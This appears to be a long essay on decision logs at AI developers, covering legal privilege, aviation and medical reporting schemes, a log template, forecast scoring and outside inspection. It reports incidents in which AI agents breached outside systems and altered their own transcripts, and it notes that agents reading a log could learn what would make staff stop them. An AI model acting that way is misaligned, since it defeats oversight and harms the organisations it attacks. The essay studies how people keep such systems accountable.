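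Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The bank had expected lawsuits when it commissioned the report, but to withhold it, the bank also had to show that the report would have been substantially different if the bank had not expected any. Its existing contract with Mandiant suggested that the report would have been much the same. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that it was written for business purposes.

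A company can also run two investigations, one for ordinary business reasons and one for its lawyers. The retailer Target did this after a breach in 2013, and a court let it withhold most of the documents from the second investigation. The law firm Clark Hill claimed in 2021 to have done the same, but the judge found little evidence that its ordinary investigation had produced any findings of its own.

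The rulings encourage companies to write less and share what they write with fewer people. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers often restrict direct contact between investigators and the client, limit who in the company can see the investigators' conclusions and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Some lawyers ask for no written report at all. The staff who repair the network may then never learn exactly what went wrong.

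Interviews can't show how often this happens, and people who dislike working under lawyers may have been more willing to describe it. A lawyer who keeps a damaging document out of court may also have served the client well. But the mechanism the study identifies applies directly to decision logs, because an organisation that avoids writing down what investigators found would hardly want a responder to record a judgement they were only 60% sure of during an incident.

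OpenAI's response in July had a similar structure. In its technical report, OpenAI lists among its partners outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also says there that it hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements to its technology, policies and procedures.

The first description supports a claim of privilege over CrowdStrike's unpublished work, while the second sounds like the ordinary business purpose that defeated Capital One's claim. A public statement of purpose can matter in court. After a data breach in 2022, the Australian telecoms company Optus announced an outside review and said the review would help prevent another breach. Optus later claimed privilege over the review, but the Federal Court of Australia found that legal advice had not been its dominant purpose. Optus lost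 its appeal in 2024.

Legal caution is a plausible explanation for why OpenAI's technical report gives so few of the staff's reasons, since statements about what staff knew on 27 June would be among the most useful to anyone suing. This doesn't show that lawyers kept anything out of the report. Any company facing possible lawsuits would hire lawyers, and OpenAI published 38 pages when it could have published two. California's lawsuit of November 2026 may reveal whatever staff wrote that day, though most material exchanged in discovery never becomes public.

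### A private journal and deleted chats

A record can be damaging even if its author never intended anyone to read it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, kept a private journal. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued the company for moving away from being purely a non-profit, and his lawyers obtained the journal in discovery. In November 2017, Brockman had written that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a commercial company three months later "then it was a lie".

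Musk's side presented this as evidence of deception. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken the passages out of context, and that they came from a period of difficult negotiations over the company's structure. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she decided that a jury should hear the case.

In this entry, the writer may have been planning to mislead Musk, or warning himself not to make a promise he might break. A good decision log would contain many sentences like it, because people who consider their options honestly will write down some that look bad later. A reader needs the surrounding entries to tell which interpretation is right, and in a lawsuit each side will quote the entries that help its case. A log with fixed headings for options and reasons might be harder to misread than a journal, because it would at least show which options were rejected.

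Google's experience shows the risk of the opposite approach. Its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees turned the history on, and Google left that choice to them even when it had a duty to preserve evidence. Judges in three competition cases criticised this:

- In 2023 Judge James Donato, in a case brought by the games company Epic and others, found that Google had failed to preserve relevant chats. The jury was later told that it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google, and it found for Epic.
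- In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google over its search business. He imposed no penalty for the deletions because they would not have changed his decision, but warned that a company that makes employees responsible for saving evidence "does so at its own peril".
- In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over parts of its advertising business. She wrote that its disregard for the rules of evidence might well deserve sanctions, but found them unnecessary because she had enough other evidence.

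The judges also objected to employees who marked ordinary business messages as privileged or copied in lawyers without needing advice. These rulings don't require anyone to create records. US courts can punish a company for losing records only if it had a duty to preserve them, and a company that never kept a decision log hasn't destroyed one. A company that starts a log and deletes it once an incident looks serious is in much more trouble, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise against starting one.

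Committees of the US Congress can also subpoena records, and committees of the Australian Senate can order people to produce them. Congressional committees have long taken the view that attorney-client privilege does not bind them, although in practice they often negotiate. A developer that has organised its records around what a court would protect may therefore find that a committee gives them less protection. Committees also often publish what they receive, unlike most litigants.

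### Protected records in aviation and medicine

Aviation and medicine faced a similar conflict between learning from mistakes and assigning blame for them. Lawmakers protected some records in each field from lawsuits, employers or regulators, but what they protected differed between the two.

Large airliners must carry a cockpit voice recorder, so pilots can't avoid being recorded. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, may not publish the recording itself, but it publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant to the accident. Someone who sues can obtain the rest only if a judge reviews it in private and concludes that a fair trial is impossible without it. The judge must then limit who can see or hear it. The aviation regulator does not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

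US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but its investigators' factual findings can be used. The ban lets the agency state a probable cause without deciding who pays damages. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a country may release a cockpit recording for purposes other than investigation if its designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

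A second American scheme covers mistakes even if they didn't lead to an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

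In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and others can report such events in confidence. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the breach from another source. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The system protects the person who reports but does not change the airline's liability to its passengers.

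Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send information about errors to a registered patient safety organisation, which studies cases from many hospitals. Material that a hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged in most court cases. The patient's medical record is not privileged, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy.

The boundary has been hard to draw. Hospitals have claimed the privilege for incident reports that state law already required them to keep. The supreme courts of Kentucky (in 2014) and Florida (in 2017) rejected such claims. The Florida court relied partly on the state's constitution, which gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical incidents.

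A decision log most closely resembles the cockpit recording, since both preserve what people thought as events happened. Under the hospital model, lawyers could obtain the log itself, as they can a patient's chart, and only a later review of it would be protected. That would help reviewers be frank, but it would do little to help the responder write frankly during the incident.

### Should decision logs have a similar shield?

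The argument for shielding the logs is that injured people might lose little by it. If lawyers advise against keeping candid logs, there will be none to obtain in discovery. If the logs were protected, the company's staff and perhaps a regulator could at least learn from them. Fear of lawsuits is also one of the likelier reasons for staff to hold back, although the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that concern for reputation alone can make people cautious.

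However, protecting the records from use in court would deprive victims of evidence if the records would have existed anyway. Brockman kept his journal without any promise of protection, and Google's employees wrote chats that three courts wanted to see. Many lawsuits turn on what the company knew, and a log entry written at the time may be the only reliable evidence of that. Somebody harmed by an AI agent would also have few other sources. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that an outside investigator often has only the system's inputs and outputs and depends on the provider's cooperation for the rest.

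A shield that protected everything in a decision log could also help companies conceal things, because a manager could record an awkward test result only there. The disputes over hospital incident reports suggest that organisations would try. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting only opinions and reasons, while leaving test results, system logs, times and legally required notices open to discovery. From the entry of 3 March, the hospital's supplier could then obtain the eleven requests but not the 60/40 judgement. The sentence about two earlier false alarms would be harder to classify, because it states a fact that was also a large part of the reason for the decision.

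A more serious weakness in the comparison with aviation is that AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, with a standing legal power to obtain a developer's records after any serious incident. The public accepts the secrecy of cockpit recordings partly because an independent agency listens to all of them after an accident and publishes what matters. METR and Redwood Research investigated in July by invitation, and OpenAI's decisions were outside their remit. If logs were protected without an agency like the NTSB to examine them, only the company would know what they contained.

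It is also unclear how much more candid logs would be if the law shielded them. Pilots have to talk to each other to fly the aircraft, so the cockpit recorder captures speech that would mostly have happened anyway. But a responder writing a log entry can leave things out. The number of reports sent to NASA shows that people will admit mistakes if doing so protects them from punishment, but not how complete their accounts are.

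One alternative is to protect the employee and leave the company liable, as NASA's system does. A responder could not be dismissed or disciplined for recording an honest judgement, and the injured supplier could still read the entry. This seems fairer to victims, and may be enough to reassure a responder who worries mainly about the next annual review. But it would not change the advice of the company's lawyers, who worry about the company's liability and often decide what gets written down.

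Lawmakers could get around that advice by making the log compulsory, as they did with the cockpit recorder. As with the recorder, the rule could have an independent investigator read everything and publish the relevant parts, and let a judge release more if a trial would otherwise be unfair. Entries that somebody had altered, or had written after learning the outcome, would lose their protection. Without the duty to keep a log and the independent investigator, this protection would mostly benefit the developer.

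## What should a decision log at an AI developer contain, and how should it be reviewed?

A useful log has to be short enough for a tired responder to fill in, yet complete enough for someone uninvolved to judge the decision a year later. Emergency services and software teams already keep records that partly meet these requirements. An AI developer could borrow most of its log from them, but would have to add fields for dissent and a numerical forecast.

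### Existing models

| | UK joint decision log | Live incident document | Architecture decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To account for decisions at an emergency | To coordinate people during an outage | To explain a design choice to later programmers |
| Reasons | Yes | No set place | Yes |
| Options | Yes | No set place | Sometimes |
| Forecast | In words | No | In words |
| Dissent | No set place | No set place | No set place |
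| When plans change | New entry | Staff update the text | New record, with the old one marked as superseded |

The closest model for such a log is the JESIP form, but commanders write their forecasts on it in words rather than numbers, so nobody can later calculate how accurate the forecasts were. The form has separate spaces for the people who made the decision and the person who recorded it. It has no space for a commander's disagreement, but it includes a question about whether the commanders share an understanding of the situation.

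Software teams often keep a live document during an outage. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes maintaining this document as the most important responsibility of the incident commander, the person in charge of the response. Several people can edit it at once, and it may be messy as long as it works. Google's *Example Incident State Document* lists who holds which role, the current status and the conditions for declaring the outage over. Staff update the status at least every four hours. The document works well for someone who joins late, but a reviewer would have to search old versions to find out what people believed earlier.

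An architecture decision record is a short file about one choice in the design of a program. In the format that the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2011, the writer describes the context, the decision and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and keeps the old one. This format suits decisions that take weeks, but someone responding to an incident needs a quicker one.

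### What researchers ask AI developers to record

Two recent papers set out what developers should record so that others can investigate AI incidents. Neither asks for the reasons behind people's decisions.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers keep time-stamped logs of model updates, changes to safety filters, changes to the tools a model can use, and deployment approvals. It also recommends logging each decision to recalibrate an alarm, counting false alarms, and storing records in a form that reveals tampering. A company that followed this advice could prove that somebody approved a release at 16:20 on 4 May, but perhaps not what the alternative was. The paper's template for incident reports lists "governance or policy gaps" as a suspected cause, but has no field for options, reasons or objections. The guidelines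 also cover only systems already in use, so they exclude most decisions about training runs.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to keep three kinds of information: a log of all the agent's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning; documentation of the system, with a list of changes for each version; and details of the agent's tools. They want investigators to check, among other errors, whether the agent failed to consider other courses of action. An investigator could use these records to tell whether the agent had considered an alternative, but not whether the staff who let it run had considered one.

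One of their examples is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A list of changes would have included the new signal from users' ratings, but not the testers' feeling that something was off or OpenAI's reasons for launching anyway. The omission is understandable because both papers try to explain why AI systems fail. A decision log could be kept alongside the records they describe.

### When to write an entry

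If staff had to log every decision, they would soon stop. A list of triggers also saves them from having to judge, in the middle of an incident, whether a choice is important enough. Langer (2025), in *Decision Logs*, a presentation for the UK pipeline industry, suggests such a list for emergencies. It includes setting up cordons, closing valves, entering premises and changing the commander. The triggers at an AI developer could be these:

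| Trigger | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Staff dismiss an alert | The advice of 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue | One line, or a full entry if the alert was real |
| Someone reports a concern and nobody acts | The team that saw the agents' message board in late May | One line |
| Staff waive a safeguard | Turning off filters for a hacking test | Full entry |
| Someone approves a release | The GPT-4o update | Full entry |
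| Someone resumes a paused run or test | The restart of 7 July | Full entry |
| Someone reverses a logged decision | The GPT-4o rollback | Full entry |

The second trigger matters because automatic monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Writing one line about each dismissed alert is also feasible, since at a minute each, the 500 alerts in the earlier example would take about eight hours a year.

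### What to put in it

| Field | What the writer enters |
|---|---|
| Number and times | A running number, the time of the decision and the time of writing |
| People | Who decided, who advised and who wrote the entry |
| Facts | What people knew, with each item marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| Rule followed | The plan or policy that people relied on, or "none" |
| Options | The alternatives people considered, or "none considered" |
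| Choice and reasons | What the decider chose and why |
| Dissent | The objection in the objector's own words, or "asked, none" |
| Forecast | The probability of a named event by a given date |
| Condition for reversal | What would make the decider change course |

The running number helps people find an entry years later. The Nottingham Inquiry (2026) questioned a witness about decision 91 in a log. The field for people would show whether on-call staff made a decision or only gave advice, which is unclear from OpenAI's report on 27 June. The labels for facts come from Sidhu and colleagues, who use them for dates and numbers in incident reports. The labels let a reviewer distinguish a responder who got something wrong from one who knew they didn't know.

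The log should include a field for the rule because people can easily misremember which rule they followed. After the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, the accepted account was that a fire control operator had opened the plan for a bomb and followed its first instruction, which was to call a liaison officer. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that the operator had made the call without consulting that plan. It took more than three years for anyone to correct the account, and anyone who tried to learn from the call in the meantime would have wrongly credited the plan.

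Dissent needs its own field because people who take notes during an incident tend to leave it out. Spearhead's guide for scribes on incident calls, for example, tells them to record the result of a poll but not how many people voted each way. That keeps the notes short, but a reader can't tell a unanimous decision from a narrow one. If nobody dissents when asked, the entry should read "asked, none", because an empty field doesn't show whether anyone invited objections.

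The forecast should be about an event that a stranger could check. "There may be some problems" is too vague, because no outcome would prove it wrong. The event should also be one that the company can't prevent by reacting. If a manager predicts that a faulty release will harm 100 customers, then withdraws it after it has harmed 12, nobody can tell whether the prediction was good. A simple solution is to forecast whether the condition for reversing the decision will occur.

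### Who writes it, and how soon

The person who decides should be responsible for the entry, even if somebody else types it. Gloucestershire County Council's *Incident management log book* allows a note-taker to help but requires the decision-maker to make sure that the decision and its reasons are correct. The council keeps decisions apart from other notes partly so that whoever takes over can find them. The College of Policing also wants commanders to consult their records at a handover, according to Police Professional's *Emergency response guidance overhauled after lessons from major disasters* (2026), which reports on guidance that the College rewrote in September 2026 after lessons from the Manchester Arena attack and other disasters. Staff are more likely to keep up a log that helps the next shift than one that only reviewers read.

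The time limit for writing an entry should depend on how quickly the decision is made. An on-call responder could write one line within five minutes and the full entry within an hour, or before handing over if that comes first. A committee should finish its entry before the decision takes effect, because evidence about the outcome starts to arrive as soon as a model is released. For comparison, the *Healthcare record keeping policy* of RDaSH, an English health trust, allows 24 hours unless local guidance sets another limit.

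Late entries are still useful if the writer gives the time of the decision and the time of the entry, and explains the delay. A police inspector whose decisions the Manchester bombing inquiry examined gave his first witness statement two and a half years after the attack. Some of the people involved were recorded on the night, but the inquiry found that the recordings had not always captured their reasons.

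Staff should correct an entry only by adding a dated note that refers to the original, as with locked police logs. Software can enforce this, and a hash commitment can later prove to outsiders that an entry hasn't changed.

Google warns incident teams against relying on the software they are trying to fix. For an AI developer, this means keeping the log where its agents can't read or change it. METR found that agents in the July incident had altered some of their own transcripts. An agent that could read the log might also learn what would make staff stop it.

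### An invented release in three entries

In this example, a company sells an agent that writes and edits code for its customers.

> *Entry 41. Decided 4 May, 16:20. Written 16:45. Release approved.*
>
> *People:* The head of product decided, on the safety lead's advice. The product manager wrote this.
>
> *Facts:* In 2,000 test tasks, the new version once deleted a file it should not have touched (known). The old version never did (known). Customers run about 2,000 tasks a day (estimated). We tested only small projects, so we can't say how it behaves in large ones (unknown).
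>
> *Rule followed:* Standard release checklist.
>
> *Options:* (A) Release to everyone tomorrow. (B) Release to 5% of customers for a week. (C) Test on large projects for two more weeks.
>
> *Choice and reasons:* A. The old version has a security hole that became public this morning. B leaves 95% of customers exposed for another week, and C leaves all of them exposed for two.
>
> *Dissent:* The test lead wants B. "The deletion happened in our longest task, and large projects mean long tasks."
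>
> *Forecast:* 10% chance that the condition below is met by 19 May.
>
> *Go back to the old version if:* we confirm ten wrongly deleted files within 24 hours.

The next morning the company releases the new version. A day later, complaints arrive.

> *Entry 42. Decided 6 May, 09:40. Written 09:55. Release continued.*
>
> *People:* The head of product decided and wrote this.
>
> *Facts:* Seven customers have reported deleted files. We have confirmed five cases, all in large projects (known).
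>
> *Rule followed:* Entry 41. We are below its limit of ten.
>
> *Options:* (A) Go back now, which reopens the security hole. (B) Wait for the limit. (C) Keep the new version but make it ask before deleting anything. Engineers need until 20:00 (estimated).
>
> *Choice and reasons:* C, though I came close to A. Most customers can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can get stolen data back.
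>
> *Dissent:* The head of support wants A. "People take a day to notice a missing file. We're probably past ten already."
>
> *Forecast:* 40% that the condition in entry 41 occurs by 19 May.
>
> *Go back to the old version if:* that condition occurs, or the change isn't ready by 20:00.

> *Entry 43, decided on 6 May at 20:15 and written at 20:30, reverses entry 41.*
>
> *People:* The head of product decided and wrote this.
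>
> *Facts:* We have confirmed twelve deletions within 24 hours (known). The change failed its test at 19:30 (known).
>
> *Rule followed:* Both conditions in entries 41 and 42 have occurred.
>
> *Options:* (A) Keep the new version overnight and try again. (B) Go back to the old version. (C) Go back, but switch off the feature with the security hole. An engineer suggested C this afternoon. Nobody thought of it on 4 May.
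>
> *Choice and reasons:* C. Customers lose one feature for about a week, but neither their files nor their data are at risk.
>
> *Dissent:* Nobody disagreed when asked.
>
> *Forecast:* There is a 5% chance that the old version wrongly deletes a file by 13 May.
>
> *Release the new version again if:* it deletes nothing wrongly in 2,000 tasks on large projects.

A later report could truthfully say that the company withdrew a faulty update within two days. A colleague reading the log could also learn that the limit of ten confirmed cases was badly designed, because confirmations lag behind the damage. The head of support had pointed this out ten hours before the reversal. The next release could have a lower limit, or one based on the agent's record of what it deleted.

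### Judging the first entry without the outcome

To judge entry 41 fairly, the company could give three reviewers only that entry and the test results that existed on 4 May. They would write down their answers before seeing entries 42 and 43. An invented review might go like this:

| Question | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What probability would you have given? | 10% | 15% | 30% |
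| Which option was missing? | None | Leave out customers with large projects | Switch off the vulnerable feature |
| Did the reasons answer the objection? | No | No | No |
| What would you have chosen? | A | The missing option | The missing option |
| Was the decision reasonable? | Yes | Yes | No |

The reviewers can roughly check the 10% figure. One deletion in 2,000 test tasks suggests about one a day among customers, so the deletion rate would have to be ten times higher than in the tests to reach the limit. The 10% therefore looks cautious if customers' tasks resemble the tests. The test lead objected that they don't, and the head of product never answered her. All three reviewers notice that her objection went unanswered, though they don't know that she was right.

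Most of the reviewers find the decision reasonable, but they would ask for a written reply to each objection and more effort to find options that deal with the security hole separately. The company then shows them the other entries, and they write a second set of answers about what to repair, leaving the first set unchanged. The company could measure outcome bias among its own reviewers by showing three other people the whole story from the start and comparing the two groups' ratings.

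Keeping reviewers blind to outcomes is difficult because everyone at the company will have heard about a failed release. The easiest solution is to review entries within days, before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, the company can use outside reviewers and remove the product's name. It should also choose entries at random, because reviewers who receive only entries that preceded an incident will guess that the outcomes were bad. The JESIP form would also need a small change because it has boxes for both the decision and its result.

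A writer who leaves out an awkward fact, or simply writes well, can also mislead reviewers, so somebody else has to compare the entry with the system logs and messages from that day. If the tests had shown four deletions rather than the one recorded, reviewers could not tell from the entry alone.

### Scoring the forecasts

Reviewers can judge one decision at a time, but forecasts allow a company to check its judgement over many. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average:

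*Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²*

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecast in entry 41 was 10%, and the event happened, so it scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Entry 42 scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If the old version deletes nothing that week, entry 43 will score 0.05² = 0.0025 and the average will be 0.39, which is worse than always saying 50%. The average is weak evidence about the head of product's forecasting, since one surprise produced most of it and the first two forecasts were about the same event.

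The score becomes more informative over a longer series. Suppose a company makes 20 releases and three go badly. The third forecaster below flagged five releases as risky, including two of the three that went badly.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 5% every time | 0.138 |
| Says 15% every time | 0.128 |
| Says 40% for five risky releases and 5% for the others | 0.107 |

The second forecaster does better than the first by getting the overall rate right, and the third does better still by knowing which releases to worry about. People also can't improve their expected score by sounding more confident than they are. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and says so can expect a score of 0.090. If they say 1% to reassure their manager, they can expect a worse score of 0.098. But scoring helps only if managers look at the scores and don't punish people for a single bad one.

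### How many decisions it takes

The first two forecasters' scores differ by only 0.01, although one of them is wrong by a factor of three. A company would need many decisions to notice such an error. Suppose staff give a 5% risk to each of 50 similar decisions. Two or three should go badly if they are right, and seven or eight if the true risk is 15%, but chance could produce four or five in either case.

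An exact binomial test turns this into a rule. With 50 decisions, the company could investigate its forecasts if six or more went badly. If the true risk is 5%, this rule raises a false alarm 3.8% of the time. If the true risk is 15%, it detects the error 78% of the time. Statisticians often aim for a detection rate of at least 80% while keeping false alarms below 5%, which takes 52 decisions.

A company that makes four flagship releases a year would need 13 years to reach 52, and the first and last models would have little in common. With 12 releases, it would need at least three bad outcomes to rule out chance at the same standard, and would catch the error only 26% of the time. It would catch a larger error more often, about 75% of the time if the true risk were 30% rather than the stated 5%.

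The number of routine decisions, such as small updates and waived safeguards, could reach 52 within a year or two. Dismissed alerts are more numerous, but bad outcomes among them may be so rare that even 500 alerts are too few. A company would need roughly 750 to tell a risk of 0.4% from one of 1.2%. All these figures assume that the decisions are independent. If one faulty sandbox causes six incidents, the company learns about the sandbox rather than about the accuracy of its forecasts.

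For flagship releases, then, scoring forecasts can't replace the reviewers. The forecast is still useful because the decider has to commit to a number that colleagues can dispute before the release.

### Letting AI write the first draft

Much of this work could be automated. Harness' *Automated Incident Response* (2026) advertises an AI scribe that joins video calls, reads the chat and has a postmortem ready when the incident closes. Osmani's *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) recommends that AI coding tools log what they changed and why. Osmani finds such logs very useful in practice but offers no measurements, and he tells programmers to check them regularly. He writes that the AI might note alternatives that a busy person would overlook, but he leaves open whether it does.

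The danger is greatest in the most important fields. Suppose that on 3 March the responder had typed only "blocked the address, letting it run, not sure". An AI that had to fill in the whole template might write that the responder "weighed the loss of evidence against the risk of a second route and chose to continue monitoring". The responder may never have considered that reason, but it is sensible, and at three in the morning they would probably approve the draft anyway. A reviewer would then wrongly praise the company for making a careful decision.

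A log entry that tidies up a disagreement is harder to spot than one that makes something up. If two people object in a meeting, then one gives in and the other stops talking, the entry can easily become "after discussion, the group agreed to proceed". Every word of that might be defensible, but it leaves out the dissent.

A developer could avoid most of this by dividing the template between the AI and a person. The AI would fill in the times, the people present and the facts, linking each fact to the message or system log it came from. It could also flag that someone seemed to object at 16:05. A person would have to write the reasons, the dissent and the forecast, and those boxes would stay empty until they did. The system would keep the AI's draft next to the final entry so a reviewer could see what the person changed.

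The company would also need to test its AI scribe. It could have people list the reasons and objections voiced in 50 recorded meetings, then count how many the AI left out and how many it made up. An imperfect AI scribe may still be better than no log, since people busy with an incident often write nothing. If an incident involves the company's own models, the scribe should not be one of the models under investigation.

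## How can outsiders learn from a log that the developer cannot publish?

A developer could usually publish why it preferred one option to another, but may have to hide some of the facts behind the choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all the company's safety information. Some of it would help people with bad intentions, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A decision log would also contain staff names and customer information.

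| What is secret | Why | Fields it affects | What the company could usually share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Competitors could copy them | Facts, options | The kind of change and its purpose |
| Unpatched security flaws | Attackers could use them | Facts, options, condition for reversal | The full entry, after repairing the flaw |
| Customer data | Customers have a right to privacy | Facts | The number of customers and the type of harm |
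| Staff identities | Strangers could harass them, and future employers could hold a mistake against them | People, dissent | Their roles |
| Commercial plans | Competitors and investors could act on them | Options, reasons, forecast | The full entry, after announcing the plan |

The company might remove the nine hours of lost training from the invented entry of 3 March, because that figure could help a competitor estimate the size of the run. It would also wait to publish the entry until it had closed the agent's way out. It might have to keep the conditions for stopping the run secret for longer, in case a later agent read them. But it could publish the two options, the 60/40 judgement and the research lead's agreement.

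Sometimes the reason for a decision is confidential. Suppose an executive approved a release because a competitor was about to launch a similar product. That reason is part of a commercial plan, but it is also what an outsider would most want to know. If the company alone decides what to remove from the log, it could delete the reason and truthfully call it confidential, so someone outside the company has to see the unredacted log.

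### Inspection on site

Outsiders have read an AI developer's confidential records before, in the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. METR sent two people to OpenAI's offices and Redwood Research sent one. They had agreed on two days but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They interviewed nine researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

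OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on how to tell readers that something was missing. For example, OpenAI removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model, and the report has a note where that context would have been. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It cited intellectual property as the reason in both cases.

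In a redaction statement on the first page, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had deleted something important and refused any wording that acknowledged it, the investigators would have had to change that statement. Readers would then have known that the report had a serious gap, even without knowing what was missing. A redaction statement would also suit a decision log. An inspector who had read about the competitor's launch could write that the company had removed one of the main reasons for the release.

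A redaction statement covers only what the investigators saw, so they also need to check whether they saw everything. OpenAI first gave investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

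An inspector could test a decision log in the same way, by picking 100 releases, restarts and dismissed alerts at random from the system logs and checking whether the decision log has an entry for each. If all 100 have one, the inspector can be 95% confident that the decision log omits fewer than 3% of such decisions.

Some readers of the METR and Redwood report thought the terms were far too restrictive, objecting to the tiny team, the narrow date range and OpenAI's power to redact. One argued that investigators shouldn't count as independent if their next visit depends on the company's goodwill.

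The investigators partly concede this in a footnote. They knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings and consider the access a good precedent. They deserve credit for admitting this, but the admission weakens the redaction statement, which depends on their judgement of what was important.

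METR had proposed a much deeper kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outsiders would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

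METR's later agreement with Anthropic is closer to that proposal. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. As of late November, METR's online publications list did not include a report on these incidents.

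However, preparing for the inspection had already helped. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing the fourth incident, from January.

Inspectors who arrive after an incident already know the outcome, which affects their judgement. They also see only the incidents a company invites them to see. The company's main risk is a leak, since an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one of them, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

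### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator already working inside the company could see a decision before anyone knows how it turns out. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

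Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, including how it responds when a model does something worrying, and an outsider can't learn those from the model.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

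OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will start with a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire looks like a contractor because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

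It is unclear whether any of these evaluators will see decisions as people make them. OpenAI's description of their access mentions models, code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible, but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or the meetings at which executives consider them. The intervention records promised to Apollo concern training, so they may cover changes to a training run rather than decisions about alerts or releases. Anthropic's pledge is more promising because an evaluator would struggle to check whether the company keeps its commitments without knowing how it made its decisions.

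Under one condition that matters a great deal for decision logs, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose this rule had applied to an investigation of 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue. An engineer might have told Apollo that they gave this advice because the alarm seemed normal for such a test. Without a record, Apollo would have needed OpenAI's confirmation to publish that, but a log entry from the same day might have counted as independent evidence. OpenAI could still have asked for redactions, but not simply because the finding was unfavourable.

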